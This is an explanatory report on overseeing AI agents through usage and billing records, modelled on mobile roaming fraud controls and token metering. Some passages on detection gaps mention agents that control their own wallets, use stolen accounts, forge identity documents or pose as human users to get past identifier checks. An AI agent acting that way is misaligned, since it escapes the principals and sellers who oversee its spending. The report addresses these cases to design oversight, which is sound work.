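# Tracking what AI agents consume across organisations as a way to oversee them

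## The idea of overseeing agents through their usage records

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling online services or buying things, with little human direction. Agents call language models that charge by the token (a short chunk of text, often part of a word) and rent computers by the hour, and some agents spend money directly. The companies that sell these things record what each customer used, mainly for billing. Overseeing agents through usage records means bringing those records together and looking for agents that consume far more than anybody intended, or that consume things without anyone's authority. The idea borrows from mobile roaming, where a foreign carrier records what a visiting phone uses and the phone's own carrier pays for it.

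### Terms

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it acts in the world by itself, over long periods, without people spelling out the steps. By that standard, an image classifier is not an agent, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday is closer to one. In *Agentic Communication Networks*, a white paper by network researchers, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the fact that an agent acts on behalf of someone else. Both points matter for accounting. Agents work unattended, so usage can build up before a person looks, and they act for someone, so there is usually somebody to bill.

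That somebody is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for it. The home organisation runs or authorises the agent. A firm that runs its own agent is both principal and home organisation, but when a person uses an agent that a software company hosts, the person is the principal and the company is the home organisation. A serving organisation is one whose models, computers or services the agent uses.

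The distinction between home and serving organisations is older than AI agents. *AAA Authorization Framework* (Vollbrecht, Calhoun and colleagues, 2000), a memo on how internet services decide whom to admit, separates the "user home organization" from the service provider. The home organisation has an agreement with the user and may know things that the provider does not, such as a credit limit. The provider grants service based on its agreement with the home organisation, without knowing anything specific about the user. One company can be both, serving other companies' users while acting as the home organisation for its own.

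A usage record is a structured entry that shows who used what, how much, when and through which account. Metering means measuring consumption and writing such records. *Diameter Base Protocol* (Fajardo et al., 2012) is the standard for a protocol that networks use to check users and report their usage. In it, an accounting record sums up a user's consumption over a whole session. More recent proposals for agents call for more detailed records, with one for each event, such as a model call or a piece of work that one agent hands to another.

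Network engineers distinguish between authentication, authorisation and accounting. As Fajardo et al. define them, authentication verifies who is making a request, authorisation determines whether they may have what they requested, and accounting collects information on what they then use. Suppose an agent asks a cloud company for a graphics processor for ten hours. The company checks that the request comes from the account it names, decides whether that account may have the processor, and afterwards records that the processor was used for ten hours.

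Li and colleagues point out that knowing which agent started an interaction does not settle whether it had permission or who should bear the cost. Likewise, even a perfect record that an agent used ten processor-hours is not evidence that anyone entitled to approve that use did so.

Permission may depend on two organisations at once. In an example from Vollbrecht and colleagues, the home organisation allows a user on the network from 9 to 11 every morning, while the provider admits everyone except between 5 and 10 on Sundays. At half past nine on a Sunday, the home organisation's rule admits the user but the provider's does not, so the user stays out. Because both must agree, neither organisation can tell from its own rule alone that a user will get in. Spending is divided between organisations in much the same way.

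### Four sellers and one budget

Suppose a firm gives its agent a daily budget of $200. In one day, the agent spends $60 at each of four sellers: a model provider, a cloud company, a data vendor and a marketplace for freelance work. Each seller raises an alert when a customer spends more than $100 in a day. No seller raises an alert, although the agent has spent $240 in total, $40 over its budget.

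Lowering the alert level would catch more overspending but also cause false alarms. The agent can currently spend up to $400 a day without triggering an alert. To guarantee an alert whenever the total passes $200, all four sellers would have to set the level at $50, because four sums of $50 or less cannot add up to more than $200. But then an agent that spends $60 at one seller and nothing elsewhere would trigger an alert with $140 of its budget left. The sellers also do not know how many of them there are, so they cannot work out the safe level, which would fall to $20 with ten sellers. Catching the overspend without false alarms requires someone to have all four sellers' figures and add them up.

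The firm will eventually hold the records, but if the invoices arrive after thirty days of the same behaviour, the agent will already have spent $1,200 more than the firm allowed. Exposure is the cost that can build up before anyone able to stop it sees the records. In *Introduction to Accounting Management*, Aboba, Arkko and Harrington (2000) wrote about dial-up roaming and internet telephony that, where there is a risk of fraud, exposure grows with every delay in processing. They suggested sending each event as it happens in such cases, even though batches are more efficient.

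An obvious objection is that the firm could put $200 a day into a single prepaid wallet and let the agent pay from nothing else. This would be a hard cap, which stops further use, whereas an alert only reports it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, describes existing payment services that reject an agent's request once its wallet is empty. If the agent has only one source of money, such a wallet fully solves the example without any records passing between companies. It does not help when sellers bill in arrears or when the agent can reach a second account. Caps can also cause waste. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems share work, gives the example of agents that hit a usage limit halfway through a job and waste what they have already spent.

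Where a single wallet is not enough, oversight is difficult because each seller has only a partial view. Chan and colleagues observe that the company running an agent can generally see everything it does, while a seller sees only what reaches its own service. They also mention that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which has faced the same problem with human traders, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers.

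### What the existing proposals are for

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues made an early safety argument for watching consumption. They suggested that monitoring systems could flag an agent that makes purchases above a certain amount, uses a great deal of computing power or runs a large number of sub-agents. The company running the agent could then pause it until the user gave explicit approval, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. They called for more study before anyone put these measures in place, and wrote that seeing what agents do is not enough by itself to reduce the risks.

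Most proposals that deal with accounting between organisations have other aims. In *ACPs*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) plan a protocol for secure access, identity checks and usage-based billing, and they expect agents to bill one another as well as their users. *Verifiable Usage Accounting for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, argues that local billing records give no common view across organisations. It lists uses including cost allocation, quota control, audit, accountability and dispute handling. Li and colleagues come closest to a safety purpose because they want networks to protect against excessive consumption and tasks that multiply out of control, but their discussion of accounting focuses on how to attribute what an agent used.

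The stated purposes are billing, quotas, audit and disputes. A record that is good enough to settle an invoice dispute may not be good enough to expose an agent acting without authority, so its use for oversight needs a separate argument. There is some precedent for using accounting records to detect misuse. Aboba and colleagues noted in 2000 that companies already managed credit risk with software that looked for unusual account activity, and that auditors used accounting data to check compliance with usage policies and security guidelines. This precedent is limited because credit-risk systems exist to protect sellers from customers who will not pay, and an agent that pays promptly can still do a good deal of harm.

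### Who gets the bill

The activity that oversight should detect falls into five cases, depending on who receives the bill. This grouping is useful because that person is often the first with a reason to look into it.

- (a) A runaway task: an authorised task consumes far more than its principal intended. The principal gets the bill.
- (b) An approved account, used for an unapproved purpose. The principal again gets the bill, which may look quite ordinary.
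- (c) A stolen account. The bill goes to the account's owner, who may not use agents at all.
- (d) An account or wallet that the agent itself controls. The seller gets its money and no principal gets a bill.
- (e) Hardware that nobody meters, such as a computer standing in the operator's own office. Apart from the electricity there is no bill, and there is no usage record.

Runaway tasks are the best-documented problem. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 across 21 software frameworks for building agents. In a typical case, an agent keeps retrying a failing step at a few cents a time, and the deployer's bill can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched public bug reports for overruns, so the catalogue shows that the failure recurs in independently built software, but not how common it is. *Teaming Up with AI* relays an anecdote about a student who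 accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal limits on what an agent may consume, opens with an engineering team that deployed four agents in late 2025 with no stop conditions, budget or live cost monitoring. In all of these cases, whoever paid the bill had good reason to want earlier warning.

An unapproved purpose is harder to spot. For example, the firm's agent might have a cloud account for testing software but spend $30 a day of its $200 on training a model that nobody asked for. The invoice would be correct and name the right agent, and the cloud company would have done nothing wrong in providing the service. Only comparing the usage with what the firm had approved would reveal the problem, and the cloud company's records don't include that approval.

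When an agent uses a stolen account, the owner knows that the charges are wrong and will dispute them, but the records identify the owner, not the agent or whoever is behind it.

When an agent pays from funds it controls, nobody disputes the payment, and the agent looks to the seller like a customer in good standing. Chan and colleagues suggest that sellers could ask for proof of human identity before high-risk actions, but acknowledge that an agent might forge or steal identity documents.

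They also discuss people who download a model and run it themselves, and note that a malicious operator might do this to avoid detection. They suggest that cloud companies look out for very large deployments, but this would miss machines that the operator owns. They also suggest that sellers of tools and services turn away agents that carry no trusted identifier. This can restrict an agent on its operator's own machine whenever it needs something from outside, though the agent might get round it by posing as a human user. Few agents are wholly self-sufficient, and one that buys data or calls a paid service leaves a record with the seller even if it runs on its operator's own computer.

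### The argument in six premises

The case for oversight through usage records rests on six premises.

1. Agents must consume resources to do the things that cause concern.
2. Someone meters those resources.
3. Someone can attribute the records, that is, tie each one to a particular agent and its principal.
4. The records reach a person or organisation able to compare them, in time to matter.
5. The activity of concern looks different from normal use.
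6. Whoever receives the records has a reason to act on them and the power to do so.

The following sections test each premise in turn. The argument needs all six to hold, so it can be weak even if each one is plausible. For example, if each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53% (0.9 to the sixth power). The 90% figure is invented, and the premises are not really independent.

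Different premises fail in different cases. The second fails when hardware is unmetered. When an agent pays from a wallet it controls, its usage can be metered but attribution fails, since there may be no principal to find. Stolen accounts also make attribution harder. The fifth premise is less secure when an approved account is used for an unapproved purpose, because the usage can look like ordinary work. A runaway task within one organisation is the most likely to satisfy all six premises.

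In the four-seller example, only the fourth premise fails. The agent consumed resources and the sellers metered them. Each seller could tie its $60 to the firm's account, and $240 is plainly different from $200. The firm had the reason and power to act but didn't have the figures in time. Each seller had its own figure and could have cut the agent off, but all four were earning money from the overspend.

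## How mobile carriers meter, settle and police roaming

When a phone roams, it uses a foreign network belonging to the visited carrier, while the user's subscription is with the home carrier. These two carriers correspond to an agent's serving organisation and home organisation. Criminals have stolen large sums by exploiting the delay between a call and its record, and carriers have responded with faster reporting and rules on who bears the loss.

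Two bodies write most of the rules. 3GPP sets technical standards for mobile networks, while the GSMA, the carriers' trade association, sets procedures for billing and fraud control. Carriers normally keep their agreements with each other confidential, but European Union law requires network operators to publish a standard offer to other carriers. These offers show how the rules are written into contracts.

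### A call from Bratislava

Suppose a customer of an Irish carrier lands in Bratislava and switches on her phone, which finds the network of SWAN, a Slovak carrier. The phone's SIM card holds a secret key and the IMSI, a number that identifies her subscription. As SWAN's *Direct Wholesale Roaming Access Agreement* (2024) explains, the IMSI starts with codes for her carrier's country and network, so SWAN knows which carrier to ask about her.

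The Irish carrier sends SWAN a random challenge and the answer the genuine SIM would give. SWAN passes the challenge to the phone and compares the phone's answer with the carrier's, without learning the key. Under SWAN's agreement, each set of this data works only once. If SWAN has used all its sets and cannot get more, the phone cannot make calls. SWAN repeats the check as the phone moves between areas and on at least one in ten calls. WIND HELLAS's *Direct Wholesale Roaming Access Agreement* (2013), which covers a Greek network, requires a check on every call.

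The visited carrier has a financial reason to carry out these checks. If SWAN, as the visited carrier, provides service without authenticating the SIM, the home carrier owes SWAN only what it manages to collect from the customer.

In the general design set out in *Accounting and Settlement*, part of 3GPP specification 22.115, the home carrier authenticates the user and then delegates to the visited carrier the authority to incur charges for that user. Each network acts as a trusted third party in a chain, which lets companies and people with no direct dealings do business. The traveller has no commercial relationship with SWAN. If she thinks her bill is wrong, she must complain to the Irish carrier, because SWAN's agreement does not allow her to contact its customer service directly.

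She then phones Dublin and talks for ten minutes. SWAN's equipment writes a call detail record, the telephone industry's usage record. *SoK*, a 2017 survey of telephone fraud by Sahin, Francillon and colleagues, lists its usual contents as the two phone numbers, the routes in and out of the network, the date, the duration and the type of call. The record and the authentication together are good evidence that a particular SIM made the call, but they don't show who was holding the phone.

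### Billing files, corrections and payment

SWAN prices its records and sends them to the Irish carrier in a file that follows the Transferred Account Procedure (TAP). According to GSMA's *IDS B2B Interfaces*, the home carrier uses the file to bill its customer, and the two carriers use it to work out what they owe each other. When there is nothing to charge, SWAN still sends a notification file, so the Irish carrier doesn't mistake a day without charges for a lost file.

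The home carrier checks the records it receives and can return one that has an impossible date or the wrong price through the Returned Accounts Procedure (RAP), a standard, automated way of handling errors that dates from 2001. Oracle's *Implementing Roaming*, a manual for billing software, lists validating and repricing records among the steps for incoming files, and dealing with rejected files among the steps for outgoing ones. These checks catch faulty records, but they don't stop a correct record of a call that a thief made.

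As well as error checks, 3GPP's design requires mechanisms that let each carrier measure the flow of charges independently, with the aim of matching the values on both sides. Comparing two parties' separate records of the same usage is called reconciliation, and it spares each carrier from having to rely on the other's total. How well it works depends on what the home carrier can measure itself. Roaming data usually passes through the home carrier's own equipment, which can count it, but a roaming customer's call from Bratislava to Dublin may never touch the home carrier's network. Summary reports are easier to accept when the home carrier has its own count to compare them with. SWAN's agreement provides for such reports on some data services, including two radio standards for connected machines, and makes the visited carrier responsible for supplying reports that the home carrier can reconcile.

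Many carriers leave the exchange of files to a clearing house, an intermediary that checks, exchanges and nets usage records between organisations. This lets a carrier maintain one connection instead of hundreds. In 2008 the GSMA had more than 700 member operators, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. A carrier that uses a clearing house still has the same obligations, as SWAN's agreement states.

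Settlement, in which the carriers work out and pay what they owe, is much slower than the exchange of records. In 3GPP's design, carriers periodically add up the charges in both directions and determine the payment. If the Irish carrier owes SWAN €50,000 and SWAN owes it €30,000, a single payment of €20,000 would clear both debts. SWAN's published offer is simpler: SWAN sends a monthly invoice and the other carrier pays it in full within 30 days. If SWAN invoices for March on 15 April, payment for a call on 1 March is due on 15 May, 75 days after the call.

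In the meantime, the visited carrier is in effect lending money to the home carrier, so it wants security. WIND HELLAS asks for a bank guarantee, which after the first three months equals three times the average monthly turnover, with a minimum of €10,000. GO's *Reference Offer for Direct Wholesale Roaming Access* (2025) also lets the Maltese carrier demand a guarantee and revise it to match its actual exposure.

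### Who can set a limit

A bank guarantee protects the visited carrier if the home carrier does not pay, but it does not protect a home carrier whose customer's stolen SIM is running up charges abroad. 3GPP's *Fraud management overview* explains why neither carrier can deal with this fraud alone. The visited carrier lacks the information to judge whether the use is fraudulent because the caller is not its customer. The home carrier knows the customer but has little control over the foreign network, where a customer might exceed a credit limit or keep using the service after a suspension.

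3GPP lets both of them set limits. The home carrier collects charging information in real time from every network that its customers may use, so it can add up each customer's charges across networks, which no seller in the four-seller example could do. It can also set a threshold for each customer over a given period, and alert staff or bar the customer when the customer crosses it.

The visited carrier also tracks charges in real time and can agree a limit with the home carrier, either for each visitor or for all visitors from that carrier together. The collective limit helps against a criminal who uses many SIMs and keeps each one below its own limit. Customers can also set a limit and choose whether reaching it triggers a warning or a block. The design also calls for a running count of the imbalance between two carriers, so that each can decide whether to continue once the imbalance passes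 a threshold.

Carriers' practice has not always matched these requirements. The specification requires real-time information, but for years the industry's standard fraud warning could arrive a day and a half after the call.

### How revenue share fraud works

The price of an international call passes along a chain of companies. In an example from Sahin and colleagues, a customer pays $1 for a call. The caller's carrier keeps 20 cents, two transit carriers that only relay the call keep 20 cents each, and the recipient's carrier gets the remaining 40. Some numbers, such as premium-rate lines for chat or gambling, cost far more to call, and the company that provides the number shares the income with whoever runs the service.

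International revenue share fraud abuses this arrangement. A criminal obtains a number that earns a share of the price of incoming calls, and generates calls to it at somebody else's expense. In the roaming version, the criminal makes the calls on a foreign network, using stolen SIMs or subscriptions that they never intend to pay for. The visited carrier charges the home carrier, whose customer has either disappeared or refuses to pay for a thief's calls.

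In *Toll fraud, international revenue share fraud and more*, a paper the security company Trend Micro produced with Europol, Gibson (2018) attributes the fraud to trust between carriers. Each carrier assumes the others are honest and pays for the traffic they hand over. A criminal who works with a complicit carrier can withdraw the money quickly, and the risk is low because the whole operation can be run remotely.

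The criminal earns more the longer the home carrier remains unaware of the calls. Sahin and colleagues report that a single SIM can make up to six calls at once. If each call costs the home carrier $1 a minute, six calls cost it $360 an hour, which adds up to $1,440 over four hours and $12,960 over 36. The criminal only needs to be paid before somebody blocks the SIM, and can then throw it away.

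The real sums can be much larger. *SECURITY*, an article by Bergen Henegouwen in the trade magazine *Mobile Europe*, mentions an operator that reportedly lost €11.1 million in just under two years, or more than €15,000 a day. As an executive at Syniverse, which sold a product for faster record exchange, Bergen Henegouwen had an interest in describing the problem as serious.

### From 36 hours to four

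The older defence was the high usage report, which alerted a home carrier to possible fraud by customers abroad. The visited carrier had 36 hours to send it. Criminals learned to work within that time, and the money had often gone before the report arrived.

In its place, the GSMA recommended that its members adopt Near Real-Time Roaming Data Exchange (NRTRDE) by 1 October 2008. Under NRTRDE, the visited carrier sends a record of each call within four hours after it ends. The length of a long call therefore adds to the delay, unless the visited carrier splits the call into several records. Some operators already had their own fast systems, but these did not necessarily work together, and a common standard was meant to fix that. The GSMA called this a recommendation, but Bergen Henegouwen wrote that members had to comply by the deadline.

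Carriers still use TAP for billing, but they now also report the same calls through NRTRDE to give early warning of fraud. A billing record has to be accurate enough to support an invoice, and carriers may spend weeks correcting it. A fraud warning is useful even without a price, as long as it arrives in time for the home carrier to block the SIM.

3GPP's *Security Requirements between HPLMN and VPLMN* lists the information that the visited network should report for fraud detection, including the dialled digits, the SIM's identity, the call's start time and duration, and the cell it came from. It notes that criminals are more likely to call certain destinations and that fraud is more common in some cells than others. A home carrier can therefore flag a short, cheap call to a known fraudulent number as suspicious well before the total cost looks unusual.

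### Who pays when a record is late

A faster procedure helps little if the visited carrier has no reason to follow it. The visited carrier earns money from every authenticated call, including fraudulent ones, and the home carrier bears the loss. Sahin and colleagues point out that operators do not all have the same incentive to fight fraud, since one operator's loss may be income for another that has done nothing wrong.

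The carriers dealt with this by making a visited carrier liable for any fraud on a call if it fails to deliver the record within four hours, as Bergen Henegouwen describes the rule. In SWAN's agreement, the annex on fraud requires both carriers to follow BA.20, a binding GSMA document on fraud prevention, and the article on liability makes each carrier responsible for charges that arise from breaking binding GSMA documents. That liability is separate from liability for negligence, which the agreement caps at 250,000 SDR (a unit of account whose value depends on several major currencies) for each incident.

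The visited carrier's liability is older than the four-hour limit. WIND HELLAS's offer keeps the high usage reports, and the liability attached to them, in force until both carriers have implemented NRTRDE. NRTRDE thus shortened the time a visited carrier had before it became liable.

Suppose a thief's call costs $500 and ends at noon. If the visited carrier sends the record at 3 p.m., the home carrier has to pay the $500, even if none of its staff look at the record until the next day. If the visited carrier sends it at 8 p.m., the visited carrier bears the $500. Each carrier loses money through the failure it could have prevented, so the visited carrier has a reason to report quickly and the home carrier has a reason to read the reports.

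The rule penalises late records, but a visited carrier that reports on time can keep earning from fraudulent calls until the home carrier reacts. It also doesn't cover the transit carriers, which keep their share of the price either way, or the carrier that receives the call, which may be working with the criminal. Visited carriers can still act on suspected fraud themselves. Both SWAN and GO may suspend a roaming customer's service over it without being liable to the home carrier.

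### Control while the call is in progress

Even a four-hour report describes a call that has already ended. To stop a call before it becomes expensive, the home carrier has to take part in it. The idea is decades old. A specification from the European telecommunications standards institute (ETSI, 1997) describes a Fraud Information Gathering System that would let home networks monitor selected activities of their customers abroad. Combined with tools for barring customers, the system would let carriers limit their exposure to large unpaid bills.

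Carriers needed real-time control for prepaid customers, because a carrier that sells $10 of credit has to stop the service when the $10 runs out. CAMEL, a set of standards for controlling calls across networks, lets them do this abroad. When the customer dials, the visited network holds the call and queries the home network, which can allow or refuse it. Later versions of CAMEL also let the home network grant a certain number of minutes, after which the visited network ends the call. Diameter, the protocol for checking users and reporting usage, can be used similarly for data. The home carrier's charging system grants a quota, and the network has to request more once the customer has used it up.

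Such a quota is a hard cap, so the carrier can lose at most the amount it has granted but not yet charged for. However, the cap requires the home carrier's system to answer every request immediately. If the connection fails, the networks must either turn away honest customers or let calls through unchecked.

Under guidelines from BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms regulators, a network operator's standard offer must include at least the first phase of CAMEL, which gives basic control over prepaid calls. An operator that has more advanced phases, or Diameter, must offer them as an option. GO's offer covers the first two phases. A carrier may therefore control some of its customers' use in real time and learn about the rest from reports.

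### What is known about the results

Before the deadline, Bergen Henegouwen, an executive whose company sold the technology, forecast that NRTRDE would cut roaming fraud by up to 90%. That figure is close to the 89% cut in reporting time, from 36 hours to four. Losses would fall by the same proportion if home carriers reacted at once and criminals didn't change their behaviour. But a criminal who used one SIM for 36 hours can instead use nine SIMs for four hours each and cost the home carrier as much.

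Later evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from companies or associations with something to sell. Fierce Network's *5bln losses stem from inadequate protection* reports a complaint from MACH, a supplier of roaming services, that many operators had still not adopted the procedure. It also gives an estimate that poor protection would cost operators about $5 billion in a year. GSMA's *Industry Services*, by contrast, states that fraud managers now have "virtually 100% visibility of roaming traffic". Visibility helps only if someone reacts before the fraudster is paid, and Sahin and colleagues concluded in 2017 that four hours was still long enough for fraudsters to make a profit.

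Revenue share fraud persisted after NRTRDE was introduced, and in 2018 Gibson described it as steadily growing and as the largest class of what Europol calls cyber telecom fraud. Much of this fraud has nothing to do with roaming, so its persistence does not prove that NRTRDE failed. For example, criminals also make the calls from hacked office switchboards, and faster roaming records would not reveal those calls. In April 2018, a working group of police forces, carriers and industry bodies ran a two-week action against the fraud and blocked more than €13.13 million in fraudulent payments. Blocking a payment can keep the money from the criminal even after the calls have taken place, if it has not yet left the payment chain.

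The most widely cited figures for fraud losses come from the Communications Fraud Control Association (CFCA), an industry body. Its *Global Fraud Loss Survey 2025 Report* puts worldwide losses at $41.82 billion in 2025, up about 7% from $38.95 billion in 2023, according to *The telecom fraud landscape in 2026*, a blog post by TNS, which sells fraud protection. The totals cover every kind of telecoms fraud, including fake text messages and spoofed numbers, so they cannot show how roaming fraud changed after 2008.

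They are also survey estimates, not audited losses. Gibson notes that many carriers do not report fraud because they fear regulation, which would make the totals too low. But an organisation that exists to fight fraud has some interest in a large figure. A writer at Commsrisk, a website about telecoms risk, complains more generally that industry associations often produce biased surveys and that companies selling anti-crime technology never question them.

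The market research company Juniper Research forecast that roaming fraud losses will exceed $8 billion by 2028, according to Greenberg's *Data Roaming Fraud Accelerates Due to Bilateral 5G Roaming Agreements*. Juniper expected data to account for 80% of these losses as early as 2024. If that is right, procedures that carriers designed for phone calls now protect against a shrinking share of roaming fraud.

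On this evidence, shorter delays very probably reduced the loss from each stolen SIM, because thieves had less time to run up charges. It is unknown whether they reduced roaming fraud as a whole.

### SIM cards that never go home

Some unwanted roaming involves no theft. A manufacturer can buy SIM cards from one country's carrier, put them in electricity meters or vehicle trackers, and install the devices permanently in another country. Each SIM passes authentication, the records are correct and the home carrier pays. But the visited carrier agreed to wholesale prices, which the European Union caps by law, in order to serve travellers, and it is instead serving devices that stay permanently. Similarly, an AI agent might use an approved account for an unapproved purpose.

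SWAN defines permanent roaming as use of its network by the same SIM on 91 days or more in a four-month period. Detecting this takes only a simple count of days, but it requires several months of records. The definition applies equally to a SIM in a meter and to one belonging to a person who has moved abroad.

If SWAN suspects permanent roaming, it can ask the home carrier for information, and the home carrier has four weeks to respond. If the home carrier doesn't provide enough information, the suspicion counts as confirmed. SWAN may then ask the home carrier to end the practice within 14 days and can charge for the traffic if it continues. SWAN may terminate the agreement if the home carrier has not proved within eight weeks that it has solved the problem, but only with the regulator's approval.

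BEREC's guidelines, published on 2 June 2026, limit the evidence a visited carrier may use. Its criteria may refer to aggregate roaming traffic but should not refer to individual customers' traffic. For example, if a foreign carrier's 10,000 SIMs generate the same traffic every night of the year, they are unlikely to belong to tourists, and the visited carrier can see this without examining individual SIMs. SWAN's definition is hard to reconcile with this guideline because it counts days for each SIM. Aggregate evidence protects customers' privacy but cannot identify the SIMs responsible, so the visited carrier has to rely on the home carrier to find them.

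The guidelines also call for a graduated response. A visited carrier can request information, charge more for traffic above an agreed total (up to the legal maximum), obtain a promise that the home carrier will enforce its fair-use policy, or ask to revise the agreement. Terminating the agreement is a last resort. The visited carrier's national regulator must authorise it in advance, after consulting the home carrier's regulator, and has three months to decide. Either regulator may also ask BEREC for an opinion.

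None of this limits a carrier's right to take adequate measures against fraud. A carrier can suspend a SIM immediately if it suspects theft, but may need months to end a roaming agreement over a fleet of foreign meters. The difference is reasonable because a stolen SIM can cost thousands of dollars in a day, while a meter that roams for too long costs little. Ending the agreement would also cut off the other carrier's genuine travellers.

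### Why it works as well as it does

Roaming depends on an identity that is hard to copy and that every network can check. The SIM ties usage to a subscription, and the subscription to a carrier that has to pay. The tie to a person is weaker, because carriers often make fewer checks on prepaid customers, who have already paid for what they use. The tie to a carrier can also fail. Slovak Telekom's *Direct Wholesale Roaming Access Agreement* lists as abuse a carrier's transfer of a range of its SIM identities for use in another network without acting as the network operator itself. Gibson also warns that criminals can make an attack appear to come from a victim, whom carriers then block.

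Each link in the chain also has a contract behind it, and the carriers examine one another before signing. A carrier that wants to roam on GO's network has to submit its registration documents, its latest annual report and an estimate of its traffic, and explain how it will supply TAP files and NRTRDE records and what it does to prevent fraud. The two carriers then test the connection before any customer uses it. GO allows itself up to three months after signature for the technical work, and an agent that picks a new supplier mid-task could hardly wait that long.

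Such examination is feasible because there are only hundreds of mobile carriers, and they belong to one association, which can define a common record format and bind its members to a deadline. Wholesale telephony is less orderly. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which about 73% of wholesale operators belonged to no industry group, and they partly blame fraud on the growing number and variety of operators since countries opened their markets. Revenue share fraud exploits this because the call starts with two carriers that have a contract and ends with a company that may be unknown to both.

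Finally, both carriers have money at stake. The home carrier pays for authenticated use. The visited carrier goes unpaid if it skips authentication, and it bears the cost of fraud if it sends its records late. These rules work because the harm is a financial loss, which one carrier can cover by paying the other. They don't address permanent roaming, where the records are accurate and the bills are paid, so carriers have had to define the unwanted behaviour separately and negotiate over what to do about it.

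## Measuring what an agent uses

An agent's consumption is harder to add up than a phone customer's minutes. A minute is the same length on every network, so a home carrier can total the minutes a customer uses in several countries. In one day, an agent might use tokens from two model providers, processor-hours from a cloud company and a data vendor's search service, and each seller measures in its own unit. Overseeing agents through usage records requires someone to meter all of these in a form that others can compare.

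### What the records contain

Because sellers keep records mainly for billing, the records usually contain little beyond what an invoice needs.

| Resource | What a typical record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Account, model, time, and number of tokens read and written | The task that the call was for |
| Rented computers | Account, type of machine, hours | What the machine ran and how hard it worked |
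| Other paid services | Account, number of calls, fee | What the agent did with the result |
| Payments | Payer, payee, amount, time | Often what the money bought, and why |

Model calls have the most detailed records, but the details are split between the provider's bill and the firm's own logs. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) describes a firm whose agents handle customer orders. The provider's bill groups charges by product and period, so it shows prices without linking them to orders. The firm's software can log each call as it happens, with separate counts for input, output, cached and reasoning tokens, but that log doesn't include prices. Even a more detailed bill would not show which order a call was for, because the provider never learns this.

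FOCUS, an open standard that puts bills from different technology companies into the same columns, is being extended to cover AI agents. According to Acharya, the version ratified in June 2026 has no columns specific to AI. The next version, planned for December 2026, is meant to show models and tokens and to name the person or agent behind a charge.

Details can also disappear when a call passes through an intermediary. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a gateway between a coding agent and its models preserved the input and output totals exactly but dropped the breakdown of reasoning tokens. The coding tool reported 3.5 times the true cost because it applied its own price list to another provider's models.

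Records of rented computers are much cruder. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proves that a meter based only on a machine's advertised specifications cannot detect overheating, worn hardware or competing workloads, because the specifications stay the same whatever happens to the machine. Such a meter also cannot detect what the customer does with the machine. The hourly charge is the same for a processor that sits idle for ten hours as for one that spends ten hours training a model.

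### Why tokens are a poor common unit

Nearly all model providers charge by the token, but their token counts are not directly comparable. Each model has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same text produces different counts. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 tokenisers on identical sentences in 18 languages. A Tamil text needed 7.65 times as many tokens as its English equivalent with Llama 3's tokeniser, but only 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. The highest count across tokenisers was 1.22 times the lowest for English text, and at most 1.21 times the lowest for programming languages. Differences between tokenisers are therefore a serious problem when measuring an agent that works in Tamil or Khmer, but a minor one when the agent writes English or code.

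The work behind each token varies much more. To write one token, a computer has to read the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and stored data about the text so far from memory. Larger models have more weights, and longer texts have more stored data. Providers reduce the work per token by serving many requests together, so that the computer reads the weights once for all of them. Aun and colleagues calculated that on one model and one graphics card, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when a request is served alone as when 70 are served together. Under other plausible settings, the factor ranged from about 10 to 48.

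The customer doesn't see how much work an agent causes on the servers. Two agents can each use a million tokens of the same model, yet one can cause twenty times as much work only because it ran when the servers were quiet.

### Why no meter can be perfect

Aun and colleagues prove that a better unit cannot fully solve this problem. They consider three properties that a meter for individual requests might have:

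- It is additive, meaning that the reading for a group of requests is the sum of their separate readings.
- It is independent of other traffic, so a request's reading does not depend on which other requests the computer is serving.
- It is exactly cost-reflective, meaning that total readings are always proportional to the resources used, at a rate fixed in advance.

The theorem is that no meter can have all three properties when requests share the resources used to read the weights. If reading the weights uses W resources and reading one request's stored data uses K, a step that writes one token for each of n requests uses W + nK.

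Suppose that W is 8, K is 0.25 and there are 32 identical requests. Serving them together takes 8 + 32 × 0.25 = 16 units per step, which writes one token for each request. Serving them one at a time takes 32 × (8 + 0.25) = 264 units to write the same 32 tokens. A meter that is independent of other traffic gives each request the same reading in both cases, and if it is also additive, the totals are the same too. A cost-reflective meter would have to show a total 16.5 times as high in the second case, so no meter can have all three properties.

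The theorem assumes that the computer reads the same weights however many requests it serves. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, and different requests need different parts. On one such model, the researchers measured 4.1 gigabytes of weights read per step for a single request and 13.2 gigabytes for 64 together. The amount per request still fell to about 0.2 gigabytes, so the conclusion holds.

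Every pricing scheme therefore gives up one of the properties. A fixed price per token does not reflect the actual cost, and the provider bears the risk of quiet periods. Dividing the actual cost among customers makes each bill depend on other customers' traffic. Renting out part of a machine by the hour covers the cost but gives no figure for individual requests.

For oversight, cost-reflectiveness is the easiest property to give up. Without additivity, nobody could combine an agent's use across sellers. If readings depended on other traffic, they would cause false alarms. In the example, the reading for an agent that did the same work every hour would rise from 0.5 units per token to 8.25 whenever the agent had the server to itself. A provider needs to recover that cost, but someone watching for a runaway agent would want to ignore it.

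### The Reference Inference Unit

Aun and colleagues propose to separate the two purposes. Their Reference Inference Unit (RIU) is the work of generating one token with the model Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics card, with 2,048 tokens of context and 32 requests served together. Published coefficients for each model convert a request's features into RIUs. These features include the input length, the output length and the product of the two, which matters because each new token requires another read of the earlier text. A request's RIU figure stays the same however busy the server is. To recover costs, the operator applies a separate correction based on how many requests it was serving at the time.

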